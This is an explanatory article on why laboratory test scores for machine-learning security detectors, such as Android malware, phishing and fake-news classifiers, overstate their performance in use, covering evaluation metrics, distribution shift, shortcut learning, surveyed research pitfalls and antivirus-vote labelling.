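# Why laboratory tests overstate how well AI security systems work in real use

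## What a detector's test score measures and when it carries over

In computer security, a detector is a trained model that labels an input as malicious or harmless, or as fake or genuine. Mail services run detectors on attachments, app stores on new apps, and companies on their network traffic. More recent detectors look for faked video, or for malicious instructions in text sent to a chatbot. To build a detector, developers give a learning program many labelled examples, and the program fits a rule that separates the two kinds. The developers then test the rule on examples they left out of the training.

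Detectors often get near-perfect test scores but do much worse in use. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) cites published scores of 0.99 out of 1 for detecting malware (malicious software), but warns that the problem is far from solved. A detector can score well and still do poorly in use because the test measures its performance on one particular collection of inputs. Whether the score carries over to other inputs depends largely on how that collection was put together.

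### Training, tuning and testing

To build a detector for malicious Android apps, for example, developers gather thousands of apps and label each as malicious or harmless, usually with the help of antivirus scanners. A program turns each app into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. The developers then divide the apps into three sets, whose roles are described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). They use the training set to fit the model's internal weights and the validation set for tuning, which means making design choices such as the size of the model. The test set should play no part in either step, and is meant to imitate deployment, when the detector receives inputs from outside.

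The finished model gives each app a score, and any app with a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 apps and the results come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless apps that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious, here 90 of 135, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, here 2 × 0.667 × 0.9 / (0.667 + 0.9), or 0.77. A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two values, so a detector that flags every app cannot get a high F1 from its detection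 rate alone. Accuracy, the share of all apps labeled correctly, is 94.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called every app harmless would reach 90% on the same test.

Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A stricter setting might catch 70 of the malicious apps and flag only 9 harmless ones. For a measure that does not depend on one threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a random malicious input gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating the AUC normally requires the scores, but if the detector outputs only yes or no, it can be calculated from the table. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a malicious app with a harmless one. The detector flags only the malicious app in 76,950 of those pairs and treats both apps alike in 12,600,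 which by convention count as half a success each. The AUC is (76,950 + 6,300) / 90,000, or 0.925.

With only 100 malicious apps in the test, the score depends partly on luck. Many researchers therefore use cross-validation. They split one dataset at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until every part has been used for testing, and average the results. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression this estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same population, not the error of the one model about to be installed. The usual margins of error are also too narrow, because each data point is used in both training and testing. In one of their simulations, with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31%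 of the time.

### Error as an average over a population

The phrase "from the same population" carries most of the weight here. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate the empirical error, which is the share of mistakes on the test items, from the expected error, which is the average over the whole population behind those items:

expected error = Σ P(x, y) × [f(x) ≠ y]

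Here x is an input, y is its true label, and f(x) is the label the detector gives it. P(x, y) is how often that pair of input and label turns up in the population, and the bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all possible pairs. The expected error depends on P as well as on the detector, so the same detector can have a different expected error in a different population.

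Two populations matter to anyone who has to judge a reported score. One is the test population, from which the test items came. The other is the deployment population: the inputs the detector will actually meet in use, with their real proportions. Write D for the expected error on the deployment population, T for the expected error on the test population, and M for the error that the developers measured. Then

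D − M = (D − T) + (T − M)

As algebra this is trivial, since T cancels. It is useful because the two brackets respond to different remedies.

T − M is the sampling gap, which comes from chance in which items end up in the test. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of test items. The detector in the table has a measured error of 5.5% on 1,000 apps, with a 95% margin of about 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000 apps, the margin would be 0.14 points. The detection rate is less certain than the overall error, with a margin of about 6 points, because it is based on only 100 malicious apps. D − T is the population gap, which does not depend on the number of test items. Testing a hundred times as many apps from the same collection would give a much more precise estimate of T but would not change D.

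Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are enough to justify inferring T from M: the test items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. If test items have leaked into training, for instance, the gap between M and T is no longer due only to chance, and adding more leaked items will not close it. They treat carrying a score over to other data as a separate inference, called extrapolation, which needs its own evidence. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, draws part of the same distinction for language models. It separates accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second figure is still T because it covers only similar questions.

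A population gap can open even when researchers try hard to prevent one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. They took new pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave the labellers the same instructions. The best model's accuracy dropped from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 new pictures, chance explains about one point of that drop. Years of tuning on the old test set is an unlikely explanation for the rest, because the later models, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, tended to lose less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that slight differences in how people had selected the pictures caused most of the drop.

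The order of the models hardly changed, though, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cite later rebuilt image collections that show the same pattern. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more firmly than claims about how often a model errs. That is useful to researchers who compare methods, but less so to someone who needs to know whether a detector will miss one attack in ten or one in two.

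### How the two populations come apart

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or test a detector and the data it receives in deployment. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020), a paper on malware, sorts these differences by which part of the distribution changes.

Sometimes the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Barbero and colleagues give the example of API calls, the requests an app makes to the operating system, some of which become more or less common over the years. How much harm this does depends on how often the detector mislabels the inputs that become more common. Suppose it mislabels 20% of the apps that use some new API call and 2% of all other apps. If the share of apps with that call grows from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate grows from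 3.8% to 11%, even though the detector labels each app as before.

The base rate, meaning the share of all inputs that are malicious, can also change on its own. Kan and colleagues collected estimates of the malware share among Android apps that range from about 6% to 16%, and they note that malicious items are the majority in records of software downloads. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines a pure change of base rate as one in which malicious and harmless inputs each look the same as before. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate therefore carry over, but precision changes. The detector in the table has a precision of 67% when 10% of apps are malicious, and would have about 15% if only 1% were. This kind of shift is also the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows the new base rate can adjust the detector's probabilities with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift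 Happens* (2021) explains.

Repair is much harder when the relation between input and label changes. Phishing sites, which imitate banks and shops to steal passwords, are an example. In 2015, fewer than 1% of them used HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers marked with a padlock, according to TechSpot's *More phishing websites are using HTTPS to appear legitimate*. By the third quarter of 2018 the figure was 49%, as Thubron reported in *Half of all phishing sites display the padlock*. The padlock looked the same throughout, but it became weaker evidence that a site was genuine. A detector that treated every site with a padlock as genuine would have missed fewer than 1% of phishing sites in 2015 and about half by the third quarter of 2018.

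In practice, these shifts tend to occur together. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a fake-news detector on articles about some topics and tested it on articles about others, and F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. But the share of fake articles also differed between the two sets of topics. When Verma removed genuine articles at random until the share matched a reference level, F1 rose to 0.94. Roughly three quarters of the fall came from the changed base rate and a threshold that no longer suited it, and the rest came from a real loss of ability to distinguish fake articles from genuine ones.

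That kind of accounting needs labelled data from the new conditions, which a buyer seldom has. Barbero and colleagues warn that it can be extremely difficult to say how much error each shift causes. Security researchers commonly call all of these shifts "concept drift", as does *ADAPT* (2025), another malware paper. The name can mislead because, strictly speaking, drift is distribution shift that arises over time, and two populations can differ just as much at the same time. A fixed test set, however recent, also does not measure how well a detector works against an attacker who watches it and changes tactics in response.

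### A shortcut that random splits cannot reveal

Suppose the 1,000 apps in the table came from two stores, C and G, and that store C supplied 90 of the 100 malicious apps and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. A detector that ignored the apps' code and flagged everything from store C would produce exactly the counts in the table, with 90% detection, 5% false alarms and an AUC of 0.925.

A phone maker then installs this detector on devices that take apps only from store G, where 10% of the apps are malicious. The detector never raises an alarm, so its detection rate is zero. Its accuracy is still 90%, because it calls every app harmless and 90% of them are. The population gap is 90 points for the share of malware missed but only 4.5 points for overall error, where T is 5.5% and D is 10%, so someone who watched accuracy alone might mistake the failure for a temporary dip.

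The problem in the example is sampling bias, which means collecting data in a way that misrepresents the deployment population. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists it first among ten pitfalls. Here it created a spurious correlation, a link between a feature (the store) and the label that comes from how the dataset was built and not from the security problem. The rule "store C means malware" is a shortcut, which is a decision rule that a model has learned from a spurious correlation.

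Random splitting cannot expose the shortcut. If the 1,000 apps are split at random into ten parts, each part will hold about 10 malicious apps, 9 of them from store C, and about 90 harmless ones, 4 or 5 of them from store C. The shortcut therefore works about equally well in every part, and cross-validation gives 90% and 5% again. Collecting ten times as many apps in the same way would give the same figures with a smaller margin of error. Checking the base rate would not help either, since it is 10% both in the test data and on the phones. The difference is that about 1.2% of the apps from store G are malicious in the test data (10 of 865), compared with 10% on the phones.

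The example also shows how a test can rank detectors in the wrong order. A rival detector that examines the code might catch 80% of malware with a 5% false alarm rate in either store. It would rank below the shortcut detector on the test set, where the shortcut catches 90%, but above it on the phones, where the shortcut catches none.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a simple neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures of the same kind very well, but it did no better than random guessing when the researchers removed the link between shape and position, because it had been using position. Rules based on shape, on position or on the number of white pixels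 would all have passed the original test, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on data from the same distribution can distinguish between them.

Much malware research relies on AndroZoo, a large public collection of Android apps. Arp and colleagues found that an app drawn from it at random has roughly an 80% chance of coming from Google Play. If at least ten virus scanners flag the app, it has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese app market. Researchers who ignore this difference when sampling will get harmless apps mostly from one source and malicious apps mostly from another. When Arp and colleagues trained a detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese markets, the address play.google.com was among its five strongest signs of a harmless app.

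Verma's fake-news data shows the same defect more clearly. All 21,417 genuine articles came from one news agency, and the 23,481 fake ones came from other outlets. A model that saw only each article's subject category reached a perfect F1 of 1.000, because the two classes had no category in common. Even after Verma removed the categories, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, a simple word-counting model still scored 0.98, down from 0.99, apparently because the agency's articles all share its house style. On LIAR, a separately built collection of short political claims, Verma's models had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. The change of format may explain some of that drop, since a one-line claim gives a model much less text than an article, but models that could really tell true from false should have done better.

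Collecting more of the same kind of data, or using a stronger model, does not remove a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large datasets still contain plenty of them. According to *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024), ordinary cross-validation on data from several sources is likely to be too optimistic about any new source, because the same sources appear in both the training and test data in each split. Verma also trained DistilBERT, a compact language model with far more capacity than the word counter. DistilBERT did better than the word counter on familiar topics, and its F1 on the validation set, which came from those topics, was 0.9995. On new topics, with the base rate held equal, its F1 was 0.69, while the word counter's was 0.94.

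## The documented pitfalls and how common they are

By 2010, researchers had spent years training programs to detect intrusions by looking for unusual network traffic. Many reported good results, but hardly anyone ran such a program on a working network. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (Biggio, 2024) calls influential. Their explanation had more to do with the task than with the algorithms. Learning programs are good at recognising things similar to what they have already seen, which suits spam filtering, but these programs had to notice attacks that nobody had seen before. Ordinary traffic also varies so much that most unusual traffic is harmless. Analysts lose time on every false alarm, and an alarm that only flags traffic as unusual gives them little help in judging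 whether it is an attack. Researchers also had very little real traffic to test on, because companies rarely share it.

Sommer and Paxson argued from experience, without counting how many studies had each fault. Arp and colleagues made that count a decade later, for security research in general.

### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

Arp and colleagues listed ten pitfalls and checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for each one. The table arranges the pitfalls by stage of the work. Its last column gives the share of papers marked "present", meaning that the pitfall affected the experiments throughout and the researchers had done nothing to correct it. These figures come from *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shortened version of the study.

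| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong | Marked "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | Sampling bias | The data misrepresents the real security problem | 60% |
| | Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Design and learning | Data snooping | The model learns from information it would not have in practice | 57% |
| | Spurious correlations | The model separates the classes by artefacts of the data | 20% |
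| | Biased parameter selection | Developers choose settings, such as the threshold, with help from the test set | 10% |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the detector properly with simpler or existing methods | 20% |
| | Inappropriate measures | The reported measures ignore the conditions of use, such as the rarity of attacks | 33% |
| | Base rate fallacy | Readers or authors forget how many harmless inputs there are when they interpret the scores | 10% |
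| Deployment | Lab-only evaluation | All tests take place in a laboratory, and the authors do not discuss the practical limits | 47% |
| | Inappropriate threat model | The authors ignore attacks on the detector itself | 17% |

Data snooping, also called leakage, occurs when information from the test data or from the future reaches the model during training or tuning. Biased parameter selection is a special case that Arp and colleagues list separately because it can easily inflate a result.

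The pitfalls cause different problems. Leakage and shortcuts usually make the score too high, while wrong labels can make it too high or too low. With the base rate fallacy, the score may be correct, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Without a proper baseline, nobody can tell whether the problem needed a complicated model.

Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disputes. The two reviewers' agreement before this step was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually treat values above 0.8 as reliable.

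When partial cases are also counted, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and leakage 73%. Lab-only evaluation, inappropriate measures and inappropriate threat models each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and only 22% of cases were acknowledged in the text. Including partial cases can change the figures considerably. For example, the share of papers with inappropriate threat models rises from 17% to over 50%.

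Arp and colleagues then wrote to 135 authors from the 30 papers and received replies from 49, who had worked on 13 of the papers. Of those 49, 48 thought the study helped to raise awareness, and all accepted that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall. But their answers about which pitfalls affected which paper matched the reviewers' findings only 63% of the time on average.

The authors admitted to an average of 2.77 pitfalls each, and the percentages in the table add up to about 2.8 per paper. Perhaps the authors admitted the clear cases and disputed the partial ones, but the match could also be a coincidence, because 17 of the 30 papers are unrepresented.

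The respondents also saw the field somewhat differently from the reviewers. Of those who gave a view, 77% thought the base rate fallacy was frequent in security papers, while the reviewers had marked it "present" in only 10% of the 30 they read. This may be partly because the respondents were describing security papers in general, and the reviewers had read papers from the most selective conferences. Among respondents, 92% called lab-only evaluation frequent. They considered inappropriate measures and biased parameter selection the easiest pitfalls to avoid, at 62% each. Leakage was the second most common pitfall in the reviewed papers, but 44% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that it is easy to avoid. Arp and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers do not yet share an understanding of it.

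### Research with language models

Language models introduce some new pitfalls. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, often without disclosing which text, and vendors change them from month to month. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) listed nine pitfalls of security research that uses or studies such models. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential to the work, and found 72. Two of their fifteen reviewers independently assessed each paper.

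The table gives the number of papers in each category. A dash means that Evertz and colleagues mention no figure.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Present | Partly present | Likely present | Acknowledged by the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Developers train on internet data without checking for tampering | 3 | – | 17 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 8 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
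| Leakage | The training data contains test material | 15 | 5 | 27 | 10 |
| Model collapse | A model trains on the output of language models, which can degrade it | 10 | – | – | 0 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model receives only part of it | 14 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Researchers use one wording of the instructions for every model, or too vague a wording | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
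| Surrogate fallacy | Authors extend their findings to models they did not test | 14 | 19 | 1 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity | Readers cannot tell exactly which version of a model the authors used | 53 | 9 | – | 0 |

Every one of the 72 papers had at least one pitfall fully or partly present, and their authors acknowledged 15.7% of all cases. Model ambiguity, the failure to name the exact version of a model, strongly affects both figures because it occurred in 62 papers and no author mentioned it. It makes an experiment hard to repeat but does not in itself make a score too high. Without model ambiguity, the acknowledged share rises to about 21%, almost the same as the 22% in the older study.

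Evertz and colleagues give two totals for leakage. Their detailed count is 47 papers, or 65%, and includes all three categories in the table. Later they write that leakage occurs in 57% of papers. No combination of the categories gives exactly that number, but "present" and "likely present" together make 42 papers, or 58%. Their later figure for context truncation, 28%, matches the sum of the same two categories. The 57% therefore probably leaves out the partial cases and contains a small error, so the detailed count is the better one to use.

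In the detailed count, 27 of the 47 papers are only "likely" cases. Reviewers used that label when, for example, the test data was publicly online before the model's training-data cutoff. Under their guidelines, "likely present" was expected to be the usual verdict, because companies seldom disclose their training data. The 65% therefore partly reflects how little outsiders know about that data. When Evertz and colleagues probed several models for memorised text from one well-known collection of vulnerable code, they found none.

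The reviewers also found leakage hard to judge. Their initial agreement on it was only 0.28 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale much like alpha. Only the surrogate fallacy scored lower, at 0.27. Evertz and colleagues report an average of 0.55 across the nine pitfalls, but the nine values they list average 0.50. However, the reviewers settled most disagreements in pairs, and only 25 of the 648 verdicts went to a larger group.

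Of the 72 papers, the 15 that try to find vulnerable code are the most relevant for judging detectors. On average, they had 2.1 of the nine pitfalls fully present, slightly more than the 1.9 average for all 72 papers.

In February 2026, McFadden, Foley and colleagues published another survey of this kind, *SoK*, on deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, often in a simulated network. They checked 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 pitfalls and found at least two in every paper, and 5.8 on average. About 41% of the papers tested their programs in oversimplified environments, and 55% dealt only partly, or not at all, with how attackers and systems change over time. However, only 19 of the papers were about detecting intrusions or malware. The rest covered other uses, from automated network defence to tools for attackers, so the average of 5.8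 is a poor guide to how many pitfalls to expect in a paper on detection.

### How far to trust the counts

Arp and colleagues did not choose the 30 papers in the original study at random. They skimmed ten years of conference papers, picked ones that used machine learning prominently and covered a spread of topics, and concede that the selection is not free from bias. Even a random sample of 30 papers would leave wide margins of error. Finding sampling bias in 27 of 30 papers would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 97%, and finding leakage in 22 of 30 with a rate from about 56% to 86%. Evertz and colleagues avoided this problem by reviewing every relevant paper they could find at their chosen conferences. Neither study covers the claims in vendors' brochures, so neither offers evidence on whether those claims are more careful, though there is no obvious reason to expect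 them to be.

The three surveys overlap in researchers and method, so they are not three independent confirmations. Arp, Quiring and Wressnegger worked on both the original study and the one on language models, Pierazzi worked on both the original and the one on reinforcement learning, and McFadden and colleagues write that they followed the review method of the other two. A team that defined pitfalls differently might have reported quite different totals.

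The surveys also treat missing information differently, and reviewers often cannot tell from a paper how its authors split or cleaned their data. Arp and colleagues counted a pitfall only if the paper, its data or its code clearly showed it, so their totals are probably too low. Evertz and colleagues also counted cases without explicit evidence, and these "likely present" cases make up more than a quarter of their total. The drop from 73% leakage in the older study to 65% in the newer one is therefore not good evidence of progress.

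Some of the definitions are also so broad that almost any paper meets them. The 30 papers included the original 2019 version of *TESSERACT*, which three members of the team had written to remove bias from malware experiments. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, so *TESSERACT* did too. The reviewers deserve credit for criticising their own work, but the result means that having three pitfalls does not distinguish a careless paper from a careful one. Biggio points out that security data goes out of date so quickly that collecting enough representative data may be impossible. If so, the 90% figure for sampling bias reflects the state of the field more than the carelessness of its researchers.

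A reader judging a score cannot tell from the presence of a pitfall how much it changed the result. A leak of a few duplicate files and a leak of the whole test set can receive the same label. Arp and colleagues measured the effect of some pitfalls in four research areas, which they chose because they had published in them. Evertz and colleagues ran four experiments, which they describe as illustrations. Nobody has measured the effect across all the papers in any of the surveys.

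Some indirect evidence suggests that evaluation design matters a great deal. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) compared careful studies of intrusion detection and found that they disagree about which algorithm is best. One ranked random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) first, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two kinds of neural network. Another ranked deep feed-forward networks first, and a third chose recurrent networks. The studies differed in every aspect of design known to shift scores by more than the gaps between the algorithms, so Le attributes the disagreement to the designs. This is an inference from a selective review, and no one reran the studies under common conditions. Still, it is less reassuring than the ImageNet case, where the models kept almost the same ranking on a new test set.

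The counts are still good enough to set a starting expectation. A reader of a new detector paper should assume that its data misrepresents the deployment population in some way, and that leakage is more likely than not. If the paper doesn't mention leakage, that estimate should fall very little. If 73% of papers have some leakage and 78% of those don't mention it (the share of unacknowledged cases for all ten pitfalls together), then the chance of leakage in a paper that doesn't mention it is at least 0.73 × 0.78 / (0.73 × 0.78 + 0.27), or 68%. This minimum assumes that no paper without leakage mentions it either. A precise account of where each class of data came from, and of how and when the test data was set aside, is much better evidence.

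Some conferences offer artifact evaluation, in which volunteers rerun a paper's code and certify the results they can reproduce. This certificate is weaker evidence than it looks, because if test data leaked into training, the rerun will repeat the leak and produce the same inflated score. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) notes that conventional artifact evaluation often misses such flaws, and examines whether language models could help by finding signs of them in a paper's text.

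## Checking where the test data came from

A good account of the data's origin can show that a score will not carry over, before anyone runs an experiment. A reader can check it in four steps:

1. Describe the deployment population as precisely as possible. "Android apps" is too vague, because one phone maker may allow only Google Play and another may allow any store.
2. List where the malicious inputs came from and where the harmless ones came from, with the number from each source.
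3. Compare the two lists. If a source supplied much of one class and little of the other, the detector may have learned a shortcut.
4. Rebuild the test so that both classes come from the same source, one that belongs to the deployment population. Then retrain the detector and measure it again.

A buyer can list and compare the sources from good documentation alone. Rebuilding the test requires the data and the ability to retrain the detector, so the buyer may have to ask the vendor to do it.

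*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) contains such a list for a benchmark of 3.6 million network flows (summaries of single connections) from internet-connected devices. In the sessions recorded for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on the local network, 86% of the flows belong to the attack. In those for DNS beaconing, in which malware contacts its operators through disguised name lookups, the share is 0.15%. A detector could therefore classify many flows correctly by recognising the type of session instead of the attack. However, 108 of the 126 sessions contain both attacks and harmless traffic, so researchers can compare the two within the same session. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server, make up 80% of all attack flows, so an overall detection rate will mostly reflect how well a detector finds that one kind of attack.

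### Malware from a different store

Arp and colleagues rebuilt a test in this way for Android malware. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina. In a second dataset, they kept the same harmless apps but used 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. At least ten virus scanners had flagged each malicious app. On each dataset, they trained the same simple linear model with two sets of features from earlier detectors. DREBIN's features include permissions, function calls and web addresses, while OPSEQS uses sequences of low-level instructions.

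| Detector and measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, detection rate | 0.964 | 0.846 |
| DREBIN, precision | 0.968 | 0.930 |
| DREBIN, accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| OPSEQS, detection rate | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| OPSEQS, precision | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| OPSEQS, accuracy | 0.972 | 0.948 |

DREBIN missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps on the mixed dataset and 154 on the Google Play dataset, more than four times as many. Its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points because ten of every eleven apps were harmless.

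The address play.google.com helps explain the difference, because the linear model had learned to treat it as a strong sign of a harmless app. Developers who publish on Google Play have good reason to include a link to the store, for example to ask for a rating, while those who publish in Chinese stores have much less. In the mixed dataset, the link therefore separates apps by store, which also separates harmless apps from malicious ones. Once the malware also comes from Google Play, a malicious app may contain the same link, and the model has to rely on other features.

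Some of the drop may be due to Google's screening of the apps in its store, since malware that gets through may be harder to recognise than malware from elsewhere, even for a detector that uses no shortcut. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the shortcut's. For a phone that takes apps only from Google Play, the lower figures are the relevant ones whatever caused the drop. Even those are probably too high, because Arp and colleagues ignored the dates of the apps.

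In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) extended the idea with five detectors. They collected 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same number of each from other stores, and combined them in different ways. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 among the five detectors.

| Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes from Google Play | The same | 0.52–0.84 |
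| Harmless from Google Play, malicious from other stores | The same | 0.81–0.94 |
| Harmless from Google Play, malicious from other stores | The reverse | 0.06–0.08 |
| Harmless from other stores, malicious from Google Play | The reverse | 0.07–0.14 |
| Both classes from Google Play | Both classes from other stores | 0.23–0.30 |
| Both classes from other stores | Both classes from Google Play | 0.26–0.42 |

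Four of the five detectors scored higher when harmless and malicious apps came from different stores than when both came from Google Play. The exception, MALSCAN, scored slightly lower (0.81 against 0.84). Reversing the stores is a harsh test because the shortcut "other store means malware" is then wrong almost every time. For comparison, a program that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.67 if half the test apps were malicious, and 0.18 if a tenth were. The shortcut does not explain the whole collapse, because F1 was still 0.42 at best in the last two rows, where the shortcut is absent. Apps from different stores must also differ in other ways.

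Chow and colleagues recommend taking both classes from the same store. If the detector has to cover several stores, they recommend reporting each store's result separately, because an average would hide the worst case. They also examined 42 Android malware datasets and found that more than half mixed apps from different sources. Forty of the 42 broke at least three of their five recommendations, which also cover dates, time splits, labelling and size. Chow's team includes Arp and two other members of the original study, and some of its members had helped build the two datasets that did best, so this review is less independent than one by outsiders would be. However, the experiments with swapped stores do not depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as good practice.

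### When the source is a real warning sign

In a mixed dataset, the store an app came from can be a legitimate clue, since malware is more common in some stores than in others. Arp and colleagues accept that a correlation can be spurious for one purpose and valid for another, and they advise researchers to state the purpose in advance. A link to Google Play is irrelevant if a detector is supposed to recognise malicious behaviour in an app's code, but the store is useful evidence if the detector is supposed to estimate the risk of an app from any store.

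But then the test has to include harmless apps from the riskier stores. The mixed dataset had none, so every Anzhi app in it was malicious. In the AndroZoo collection, according to Chow and colleagues, 29% of the malicious apps and 1.6% of the harmless ones come from Anzhi. If 10% of all apps were malicious, about two thirds of the apps on Anzhi would be malicious. Coming from Anzhi would then be a strong warning sign, but a detector that flagged every app there would be wrong about one in three.

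### When a repaired dataset rescues the method

A large drop in performance on cleaned test data does not prove that a method is worthless. Arp and colleagues showed this with programs that identify who wrote a piece of code. They used 1,632 files from the Google Code Jam 2017 contest, written by 204 programmers solving the same eight problems. Under time pressure, most contestants had pasted their own template of ready-made code into their solutions, including parts they did not need. These templates identify their owners but reveal little about programming style, and Arp and colleagues note that code outside contests differs in this respect.

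The researchers wrote a tool that deletes unused code and tried it with two leading methods. When they cleaned only the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also cleaned the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% below the original level for one method and 7% for the other. The models had relied on the templates when they were available, but could learn real habits of style without them.

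The 48% matters most to someone who has bought a finished model, because that model will rely on templates when checking files that have none, while the result after retraining is more useful for deciding whether the method is worth pursuing. Retraining does not always recover as much performance. DREBIN still missed 15% of the malware after being retrained from scratch on the Google Play dataset.

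### Labels from antivirus votes

Even when the malicious and benign apps come from the same store, they can misrepresent it, depending on how researchers decided which apps were malicious. Nobody can examine millions of files by hand, so researchers usually use VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on a file and reports each verdict. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* that VirusTotal gives no overall verdict and that the products often disagree. Researchers therefore call a file malicious if enough products flag it.

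There is no agreed threshold. *EMBERSim* (2023) describes a threshold of 40 products for EMBER, an older collection of Windows programs, and Chow and colleagues found thresholds of 15 and 4 in two leading Android datasets. *Maat* (2020) warns that the same threshold can mean something different a few years later because VirusTotal changes its list of products. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends a threshold of 4 after comparing how well a classifier performed with each candidate. This method is questionable because the threshold that produces the best score may leave the easiest problem rather than the most accurate labels.

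Researchers usually put files with some votes, but fewer than the threshold, in neither class. In AndroZoo, a threshold of 4 removes more than 56% of the apps that at least one product flags. A detector in use cannot skip these apps, so Arp and colleagues say researchers must not remove inputs with uncertain labels from the test data.

The threshold's effect on the score varies. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt one dataset with a threshold of 2 products instead of 15, the best detector's average F1 over the test years fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and its average over the last 18 months fell to 0.68. A threshold of 4 made almost no difference over the whole period. On another dataset, thresholds of 2, 4 and 15 gave similar yearly results. Low thresholds also include more harmless apps that one or two products flagged by mistake, so part of the drop may come from wrong labels.

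In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a large new collection of files and measured how much worse a malware detector does on difficult ones. They called a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and harmless if none did when they scanned it again at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded everything in between. They also set aside 6,315 files that every product had missed at first and at least five flagged later. Their detector had an AUC of 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.954 when these files replaced the ordinary malware. This means the chance that a malicious file scores lower than a harmless one rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. Joyce and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Much of that fall occurred because malware made up half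 of the ordinary test set but only about 2% of the difficult one.

Even the difficult set contains only malware that antivirus products eventually caught. If they never catch a malicious file, it stays in the harmless class, and the test counts a correct detection of it as a false alarm. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of Mac malware, reports files that no product flagged but that researchers later linked to malicious behaviour.

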